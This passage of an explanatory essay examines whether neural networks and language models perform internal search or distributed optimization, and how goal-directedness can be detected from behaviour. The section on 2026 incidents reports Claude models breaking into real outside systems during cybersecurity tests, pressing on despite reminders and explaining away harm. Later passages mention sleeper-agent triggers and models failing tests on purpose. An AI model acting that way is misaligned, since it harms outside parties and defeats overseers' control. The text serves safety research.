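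About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned to favor safe play in general, which is sensible in most positions. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. When the researchers ran these puzzles through the search program used in training, it put an average of 93.1% of its effort into the correct move, so training on the puzzles would have rewarded the right answer. The preference for safe play probably came from more ordinary positions and carried over to ones where safe play was wrong.

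Barnett's hypothetical agent had a harmless route planner inside a set of rules that could send the agent to Paris at the wrong time. The chess network is a real example of a similar arrangement, since a preference outside the look-ahead can decide which move the network plays. Someone who understood the look-ahead perfectly would still predict the wrong move in thousands of these puzzles.

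## Does training favor internal search, and do language models use it?

The Sokoban and chess networks learned to look ahead though nobody programmed them to. But looking ahead helps on almost every move in those games. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, where the benefit is less obvious, so we can't tell from games whether to expect search in language models.

### The case for search

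*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, argues that training favors mesa-optimizers when a task is varied enough, because a network that searches can work out what to do in each situation as it arises, without training having to prepare it for every one in advance.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a simple model to illustrate how training across more varied situations can favor search. The model measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and each situation needs completely different behavior. Training could use all the bits on rules of thumb, or use 500 to build a search procedure that adds 10 bits in every situation and the rest on rules. With 10 situations, rules alone provide 100 bits per situation, while search and rules together provide 60.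 With 100 situations, rules alone provide 10 bits and the combination provides 15. In this example, including search provides more optimization per situation once there are more than 50 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It assumes, for example, that the situations have nothing in common. In practice, a rule such as "don't walk into walls" helps in every maze, so rules of thumb are much more useful than the model suggests.

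Their other argument is that a list of turns for solving one maze gets longer as the maze grows, while a program that can solve any maze stays the same length. If training favors short programs, it might produce the general maze solver even when it uses only one maze.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also gives reasons to doubt that training would produce search. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which favors working out good rules during training over searching on each run. A penalty on running time would have the same effect. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance.

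### The reply from fixed compute

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* accepts that search programs are short but argues that gradient descent doesn't favor short programs. A short program can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmers time, but a neural network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever algorithm it implements.

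The post gives rough figures for a network's computing resources: at most 50 steps in a row, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A network that uses some of these resources to score bad options has less left for a better direct rule. According to the post, training is likely to produce something more like a large collection of rules of thumb.

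This is a good argument against one kind of optimization, evaluating many candidates and returning the best. The post explicitly allows for other kinds. Training might still favor control, as in a thermostat that compares the temperature with a target, and it might favor networks that represent the outcomes they bring about. The post also makes an exception for tasks such as random mazes, where rules have few shortcuts to exploit. Sokoban is a similar task, so the network's partial form of search there doesn't contradict the post.

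In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the definition. He uses "search" for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution, and he said the best methods evaluate very few candidates. He added that people solving a hard problem mostly think about subproblems and analogies. The post's author agreed with this description of people but called their method "not very search-like".

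The disagreement matters because the compute argument is much stronger against the narrow kind of search. Breaking a problem into parts saves computation, so a tight compute budget could even encourage it. A network that solved problems this way might consider only a few options and still be able to pursue many different goals, which was the original worry.

### What fits into one pass

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each one. In every layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and ordinary neurons then process it. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

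Within a pass, each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. If every step of a calculation depends on the previous one, a network with 50 layers can perform roughly 50 steps. It couldn't follow a route through 200 corridors one corridor at a time. A longer prompt doesn't add steps, because attention carries information forward through the text but not back to an earlier layer.

A network can partly get around this limit by doing more in parallel. In a maze with 64 squares, one layer might find which squares are one move apart, the next which are up to two moves apart, then four, and so on. Six doublings cover a 64-move route. This takes more memory, because the network has to keep track of about 4,000 pairs of squares. A single pass is therefore better suited to a wide, shallow search than to a long one that keeps changing direction in response to what it finds.

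Writing text removes this limit, because the first layer can read each new token on the next pass and continue the calculation from there. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also mentions recurrent-depth models, which can take extra steps without writing anything by repeating a block of layers as many times as needed. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory between steps to favor mesa-optimizers, because it lets a network finish a longer calculation.

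### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Some optimization algorithms are short enough to fit into a few layers. Language models can often learn a pattern from examples in the prompt, even though their weights don't change. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the model does this by running gradient descent on the examples during the forward pass.

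Suppose a prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. The rule has the form y = wx, and the right value of w is 2. Gradient descent can find it by lowering the squared error

L(w) = [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]/4.

Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.2, the first step changes w by

0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = 1.

The error L falls from 5 to 1.25, and the prediction for x = 3 becomes 3. A second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

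An attention layer can produce the same prediction without calculating w. In a simplified form called linear attention, the layer multiplies the x it needs an answer for by the x of each example, and uses the result to weight that example's y:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3.

The same layer can also subtract its prediction for each example from that example's target value, which leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. Each layer does one step of gradient descent, and a second layer that repeats the calculation with these remainders adds 1.5 to the prediction, giving 4.5.

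This shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on random problems of this kind, each with ten examples of ten input numbers. A trained network with one linear attention layer made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Its weights also matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand, apart from differences in scale that have no effect. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they had learned to correct for the curvature of the error.

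Later researchers disputed which algorithm this is. With one input, as in the example, a step size of 0.4 reaches the right answer immediately. With ten inputs, the error usually curves more steeply in some directions than in others, and no single step size suits them all. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies networks that rescale the step to allow for this. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which is also an optimization algorithm but uses the curvature itself and needs far fewer steps.

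A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes mainly from linear regression. Ordinary transformers also rescale their attention weights to be positive and add up to 1, but von Oswald and colleagues left this step out of their construction. They expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

The match between attention and gradient descent is also weaker evidence of internal optimization than it may seem. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) reviews the converse result that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same output as linear attention over all its training data. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but the layer doesn't look through its training data each time it runs. Calling a single attention layer an optimizer similarly redescribes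 a weighted sum. The claim is more substantive for several layers in a row, where each layer works on the errors left by the previous one.

Engineers have since built on the connection deliberately. MesaNet, named after "mesa-optimization", is a version of linear attention with a more sophisticated rule for updating what the layer has stored. Schlegel and colleagues turned the update rules from MesaNet and a related design into new methods for training ordinary networks, which were competitive with Muon, a recent training method. People who build an optimizer into a layer know what it optimizes, so they don't have to discover that layer's objective.

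Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers. The networks do reduce the error on the examples through a series of improving steps, but this doesn't make them agents. The process produces a prediction rather than an action, and it starts over with each new prompt. It doesn't take into account what happens after the prediction, so nothing in it would favor acquiring resources or behaving differently when observed. An agent could use such a process as a component, but the agent's goals would have to come from somewhere else.

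### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

Planning is closer to what worried Hubinger and colleagues, and poetry is a convenient way to test for it. A model writing a rhyming line could choose the last word only when it gets there, or choose it early and write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents a recognizable concept, such as a word. The researchers had expected the model to pick the rhyme at the last moment.

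They then suppressed these features and strengthened one for "green". This changed which word was likely to end the line, but only when they intervened at the line break. The study is good evidence that the early activity affects the rhyme.

The method has limits. To find features, the researchers trained a second, more readable network that imperfectly imitates parts of the first. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. Across all the behaviors they studied, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

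Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A planned word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and must also shape the words before it (backward planning). They say the rhyme study met both conditions, since changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it.

The simplest test requires the model to plan only one word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models tested, the two smallest always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Zeroing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Making those features five times stronger often corrected models that had chosen the wrong article.

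Couplets were harder. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often had a rhyme ready in advance, but they seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models keep the rhyme. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than probes at later positions. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new line took the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including one with 70 billion weights, the replacement had almost no effect, even though the probes had worked. Those models kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line. The 63% is an average over only five pairs of prompts, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

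*What's the plan?* (2026) seems to offer more support for planning, reporting evidence of it in 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Ma and Rui tested whether the line break controls the rhyme, and a model could plan using information it stores elsewhere. But the amount of planning researchers find clearly depends on the model and the test.

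Even Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan rhymes without search. "Rabbit" and "habit" look like candidates, but the published evidence doesn't show the network working out how good a line each would make and choosing on that basis. One word could just be more strongly active than the other, as with the competing routes in the Sokoban network.

### Scores that don't decide

If language models search, they also need scores. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for scores in three language models acting as agents. In one task, the model had to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid with obstacles, and could see only the neighboring squares. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to predict how far from the goal each possible move would leave the model, given the obstacles found so far.

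The probe usually identified the best move, including when the model had to make a detour. But the models often chose a different move. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The reverse happened in less than 2%. There was a similar but smaller gap in a simulated online shop.

One interpretation is that the models calculate good scores and then fail to use them. However, *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that a probe can read information about alternatives for several reasons. The network may have computed the consequences of each option, it may only represent how things in its surroundings relate to one another, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer. On a small grid, a probe with access to the positions of the obstacles and the goal could compute part of the answer itself.

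The interventions support this caution. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe reads had weak and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a different direction, which they found by comparing activations for better and worse options. Used together with the probe, it raised one model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452. So something connected with value influences the choice but doesn't reliably determine it. The models were also fairly small and did poorly at the tasks, so the leading models may use such information better.

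### Wrong goal or hot mess?

If a model's behavior doesn't follow from any consistent scoring of its options, its failures may not look like the pursuit of a goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same tasks many times and separating two kinds of error:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

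The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder tasks take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

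Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The paper predicts that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

The measurements support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behavior becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The tasks also had clear right answers that matched what the models were supposed to do. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that when developers train a model toward a badly chosen goal, bias from that goal could dominate as the model improves.

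They also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model is a dynamical system, and that very few of all possible dynamical systems, a vanishingly small share, optimize one fixed loss. This is true of exact optimizers, but a system can be effective without being exact. For example, the slime mold model still finds the shortest path if its tubes react at different constant speeds. Training also doesn't pick systems at random from that set.

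### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

One of the paper's experiments bears directly on mesa-optimization. The researchers wrote a program that goes downhill on a bowl-shaped function in steps of a fixed length. The bowl curved 50 times more steeply in one direction than in another, which made the bottom harder to reach. They trained transformers of different sizes to read the current position as a string of digits and write the program's next step. Each transformer then had to continue from its own steps.

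Larger transformers got closer to the minimum. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, so a larger share of the remaining error was incoherent. Incoherence also rose with the number of steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

They compare this to training a model to be a mesa-optimizer, but the network only had to learn which step goes with which position. It never needed to calculate the height of the bowl or compare two steps, just as Barnett's lander only needed to react to red ground. The repetition also happened outside the forward pass, since the network wrote each step as text and read it on the next pass. The experiment is better evidence about how errors build up when a network imitates an optimizer than about whether a network with its own objective would keep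 pursuing it.

### Search outside the network

A language model that never compares options within a single forward pass could still carry out an explicit search by writing out its reasoning. In this written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, the model can propose a plan, point out a flaw and try another. The text stores the candidate plans and the model's judgments about them, so the network's fixed number of layers doesn't limit how long the search can continue.

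A simple script can also search by making repeated attempts. If a model solves a programming problem 5% of the time, the script can sample 100 solutions and keep one that passes the tests. The chance of at least one success is more than 99%. The script selects the solution, and the model may only produce varied answers.

Combining several attempts at a question doesn't always involve search. Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 attempts at the same question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones, and it doesn't score the attempts or choose between them.

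Several agents can also divide the work, each following a different approach. The team searches explicitly if a coordinator compares their results. If each agent only reacts to files the others have left, the process is closer to distributed optimization, and the team might settle on a plan that no single agent compared with the alternatives.

| Where the search takes place | What holds the candidates | What can score them |
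|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Activations | Other activations |
| Written reasoning | Text | Written judgments and the results of actions |
| Repeated attempts | Separate answers | Tests, votes or another model |
| A team of agents | Messages, files and separate agents | A coordinator, tests or other agents |

Under the 2019 definition, only the first row is internal search if "the system" means the network alone. The other rows can also qualify if "the system" includes the network's written reasoning, its tools and the script that runs it. For someone affected by what the system does, the larger system matters more.

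### Which kind was at work in the 2026 incidents?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

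The models alternated between written reasoning and actions, and when one approach failed they often tried another. Combining written reasoning with trial and error let them pursue a task for far longer than a single forward pass allows. They did not work as a team, since each run used a single copy of a model and Anthropic found no coordination between copies. Also, nobody ran many attempts and kept only the most successful attack.

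It is much harder to tell whether the models also searched internally. In one experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the most serious incident with stronger clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to write that they might be real, but its actions hardly changed. Its actions therefore didn't depend entirely on what it wrote about its situation. Either a hidden plan or a habit of continuing with the task could explain this. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's activations gave only weak evidence.

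Another experiment gives some support to the habit explanation. When researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise immediately before an action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A planner that checked every step against a fixed set of rules would have obeyed equally well in both cases. The model's recent activity seems to have made more of the same activity likely. This kind of positive feedback doesn't require search, although the model could still have searched for ways to carry on.

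Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The models pursued that task with too little regard for harm, and they tended to explain away evidence that the harm was real. This fits neither possibility in the "Hot Mess" paper, because the behavior was persistent but didn't serve a strange goal acquired in training.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with one of the same models during a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) simulated versions of that test and found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. As in the grid experiment, a model can have the relevant information and still not act on it.

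According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. These runs illustrate a limit of error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. If each run with unauthorized actions counts as an error of 1 and the rest as 0, the average squared error is 9/43, or about 0.21. The squared bias is only 0.04, so about 79% of the error is variance. That figure would be the same whether the nine runs contained brief slips or hours of determined effort, because it measures how much the runs differ from one another, not how consistently the model pursues something within a run.

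## Can distributed optimization be detected from behavior?

Counting how often a system does something, as in those 43 runs, doesn't measure how hard it would be to stop. A better test is a perturbation test, which blocks the system's usual route to an outcome to see whether it gets there another way. A burglar who finds the front door locked tries the windows, but a person delivering leaflets moves on to the next house. The slime mold model is a good place to try this test because we already know how it works.

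### Cutting a tube

Take the two tubes of lengths 1 and 2. By time 10, the short tube has almost all the conductivity and the long one is down to about 0.005. Suppose someone now cuts the short tube. The pump still pushes one unit of liquid through the network, and all of it has to go through the long tube. The adaptation rule for that tube becomes

dD/dt = 1 − D.

Its solution is D = 1 − 0.995e^(−t), where t is the time since the cut. The long tube replaces the cut route, reaching half its full conductivity after about 0.7 units of time and 95% after about 3.

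Waiting longer before the cut makes almost no difference. By time 100, the long tube's conductivity would be around 10⁻²², and it would still need only 0.7 time units to recover halfway. This quick recovery reflects a weakness of the model more than a strength of the organism. The model assumes that the pump can supply any pressure, and even at time 10 the nearly closed tube needs about 400 times the pressure that was enough before the cut. A real tube that narrow would probably have disappeared, but the model loses a tube for good only if its conductivity is exactly zero.

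When a shortcut of length 0.5 is added and the short tube is left intact, the network never uses the shortcut if its conductivity starts at zero. With a starting conductivity of 0.001, the shortcut overtakes the old tube after about 7.6 units of time.

A planner with an up-to-date map would pass both tests immediately. The living organism could also pass both, but slowly, by growing into empty ground. The flow model passes only where a trace of a tube already exists.

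However, a system can fail the second test and still have a plan. The Sokoban network plans, yet it sometimes ignored a new shortcut. A planner with an outdated map would also miss new shortcuts.

### How well does a goal predict what a system does?

Several researchers have tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. An observer first chooses a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The observer then predicts that the system will take each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected score). When β is zero the prediction is a random choice, and when β is large the system nearly always takes the best action. For a single decision,

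MEG = the highest average, over all β, of ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n),

where p is the predicted probability and n is the number of possible actions. For a series of decisions, the observer adds up the terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that choice a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50. Random guessing would give −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behavior is just as predictable.

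At the split in the four-route maze where one branch was clearly shorter, all 14 tubes took it, which gives the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal "take the shorter branch". The goal "take the branch on that side of the maze" also scores 0.69, because the maze had the same layout every time. Testing a mirror image of the maze would distinguish the two goals.

A larger experiment was similarly ambiguous. MacDermott and colleagues scored agents that behaved perfectly in a small grid with a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four along each of two edges, the agent's score for the intended goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of optimization because many behaviors achieve it. When they used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares,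 so its behavior looked like pursuit of those squares alone.

MEG can't be calculated just by watching a system. The observer has to decide which choices and outcomes to include, and be able to try out other behavior in the same environment. If the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure, its score can be misleadingly low.

### Agent or device?

A goal that predicts behavior is less impressive if a simple rule predicts it equally well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two explanations directly. An agent chooses good actions for some goal, with occasional mistakes, while a device reacts to its inputs by fixed rules. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

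P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)],

where each probability is an average over many possible goals or rules.

One test used a triangle that moved around a grid containing four colored balloons. A path straight to one balloon was about 900 times as likely to come from an agent as from a device. Running in circles for 25 steps favored a device by hundreds of millions to one. A clumsy 66-step path to a balloon 36 steps away still favored an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach.

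Whether distributed optimization can be detected from behavior depends on which explanations the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues analyzed a path that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. It looked like the work of a device until they allowed for agents that change goals, which made an agent a much more likely explanation.

A result of "agent" also isn't evidence of search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without its usual search program. A full description of the network would be an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short. For the slime mold, it is less obvious which description is shorter. Before anyone had written down the tube rule, "it wants a short path" was probably the best description available. An observer who includes that rule among the possible devices has much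 less reason to call the model an agent.

The method has had little testing on anything complicated. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tried it only in small gridworlds.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. This is the definition closest to a perturbation test.

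A mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the probability of getting it is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if the mouse heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. Suppose researchers make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that has learned about the change should head left, while one that just runs toward the side where the cheese usually is will keep heading right.

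In the full procedure, researchers change one feature at a time while holding the others fixed, let the system learn about the change, and record whether its behavior changes. They then repeat this after cutting some of the links between causes and effects. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, then position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

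Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have designed it differently for such a heater. They also count the training of a network as an agent, but usually not the trained network, whose weights no longer change. The slime mold's tube rule isn't an agent by the same test, because a tube would still widen whenever its flow exceeded its conductivity, even if wider tubes carried less liquid.

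Language models are harder to classify because people can tell them what has changed. A model told that the left and right controls have been swapped can often adjust its behavior without any change to its weights.

| Measure | What the observer does | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | Predicts behavior from a goal and compares the result with chance | Candidate goals, and a way to try other behavior in the same environment |
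| Agents and devices | Compares explanations that use goals with explanations that use rules | A list of possible goals and rules, and how likely each one is |
| Discovering Agents | Changes how actions affect the world | The relevant variables, control over each of them, and a system that can learn about the changes |

MacDermott and colleagues also criticize the last method because its results for essentially the same mouse depend on which variables researchers label as mechanisms.

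### Tests on language models

A model may fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to, or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

For example, suppose a model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimeters on average. The model measures well enough to build one of 18 centimeters, but it builds one of 17. It gains two of the three centimeters it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks, such as measuring one block with an inaccurate ruler.

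Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then didn't. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be more thorough.

Everitt and colleagues included a perturbation test in which a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down when it reached a certain height, and the model could start again or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on goal-directedness tended to rebuild more. However, in the measuring task, weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which someone who only counted measurements could mistake for determination.

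*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in mazes that it could see in full. Rotating the mazes, reflecting them, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference to the model's performance, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for the top right.

They then added a key and a locked door. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

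This resembles the behavior of the agents that hoarded keys, though nobody had rewarded this model for collecting keys in these mazes. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys usually lead to progress in games. The test reveals a tendency to go for keys that could matter in other settings, but not whether the model values keys, expects to need one, or has picked up a habit.

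### What can extra thinking time show?

The Sokoban network does better with extra thinking time, but this doesn't show whether it searches. Extra time helps a program that searches, because it can check more routes and has a better chance of finding a good one. It also helps the flow model, which does no explicit search, because the short tube keeps growing relative to the long one.

Comparing how long different problems take is more informative. Suppose one tube of length 1 competes with some tubes of length 2, and all start with equal conductivities that add up to 1. The short tube reaches 99% of the total conductivity after about 8.5 units of time if there is one long tube, and after about 16 if there are a thousand. A program that measured the routes one by one would need about 500 times as many measurements in the second case.

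Routes of nearly equal length slow the flow model but not a program that has the exact lengths. A system may be checking options one at a time if its decision time rises steeply with their number, whereas the options may be competing gradually if the time rises as they become more alike. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a program could check many routes at once, and a program with noisy measurements would also need longer to separate two similar routes.

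Arghal and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's activations in a maze task before and after it wrote out its reasoning. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before the reasoning, although the probe got only about 7% of five-move sequences right. The layout of the maze also became harder to decode after the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have focused the model on its next step. We would expect this whether the model had gradually settled on one option or had finished a search and dropped the alternatives.

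### Does everything fit some objective?

An observer who has seen what a system did can always find an objective that the behavior maximizes. For example, a mouse that goes left, left and then right perfectly maximizes a score that rewards that sequence. *Defining optimization* treats this as a problem that a good definition must clear up, but not as a serious threat.

MEG has the same problem if the observer includes the system's own actions among the possible targets, because any fixed behavior then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. They suggest leaving the system's actions out of the target, or penalizing complicated utility functions.

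The simplest way to avoid fitting an objective to the results is to name it before the test. Ten choices between left and right can produce 1,024 different sequences. An observer who can choose afterwards among 1,024 objectives, one for each sequence, can explain any result. If the observer names a single objective in advance, random choices would match it in only one of 1,024 tests on average.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can name the objective precisely enough. When a mouse goes to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it is unclear whether it would still go there if it could eat the cheese only later. They also note that when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They conclude that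 goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system and can't be an objective property.

This is a fair criticism of any single score, but it is weaker against perturbation tests. Researchers can replace the cheese with another kind or delay the meal, and each result narrows down what the mouse will do next. They can predict that it will go around a wall without settling what it "really" wants.

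### When good tests give the wrong answer

A system can pass a perturbation test by using a stored response. Suppose testers can block any of 20 corridors in a maze. A list of 20 detours would cover every case in which one corridor is blocked, and a system that used the list would look exactly like a planner in those cases. Covering every pair of blocked corridors would take another 190 entries, and covering every set of three would take another 1,140. Blocking several corridors at once therefore makes the test harder to pass with stored responses, although a trained network could also have learned general rules that cover many of the combinations.

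Tests can also miss misbehavior. If a system misbehaves in 1% of situations, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen tests will all miss the problem, and a 5% chance that 300 tests will. These figures assume that testers sample from the situations the system will meet. Random tests would miss the hidden behavior in "Sleeper Agents" unless a prompt happened to give the right year. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with a hidden goal might also fail a test on purpose.

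Even an honest and perfectly competent optimizer can be unpredictable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has correctly learned that treatment A helps 40% of patients and treatment B helps 60%. The AI then has to treat people who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had.

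Two different internal models of the disease fit all the earlier data. According to the first, treatment A would help 20% of the new patients and treatment B would help 80%. According to the second, A would help 80% and B would help 40%. An AI with the first model would prescribe B and an AI with the second would prescribe A, but they would have behaved identically until then.

Bellot and colleagues also work out when past behavior can rule out a choice. In this example, observers can rule out A if two shares total more than 100%: the share of patients on B who had that blood pressure and did well, and the share of patients on A who had it and did badly. Here they are 40% and 20%. If they were 80% and 60%, a competent AI would not choose A. Past behavior is more informative when the new condition was already common.

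Testing a system on many different goals also helps. *General agents contain world models* proves that such tests can reveal what the system has learned about its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to environments that are partly hidden or random.

Slime molds show the risk of inferring too much from behavior. Reid describes an experiment in which researchers briefly exposed plasmodia to cold, dry air at regular intervals. After three rounds, the plasmodia slowed down when the fourth was due, and seemed to expect it, even though it never came. Reid suggests that the body's own rhythms might keep the time, but nobody had tested this.

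### What behavior can establish about danger

If a system keeps reaching a harmful outcome after testers block one route and then another, it is dangerous whether it plans, settles gradually or works from a list. One clear result of this kind shows that the barriers don't hold, while a hundred tests in which the system gave up show much less, because they cover only the obstacles testers thought of. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's models often tried another approach when the first one failed, which is good evidence that a single barrier would not reliably stop them, whatever was happening inside the networks.

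Opening a new route tests for a different danger. Closing every existing route will contain a system that can only fall back on those routes, but a system that uses a new opening as soon as one appears might also find a gap its operators have overlooked. Testers can look for this by adding openings that training could not have covered, such as an unfamiliar tool or a permission granted by mistake. If the system ignores an opening, that is only weak reassurance, since it may have missed that one and could still use the next.

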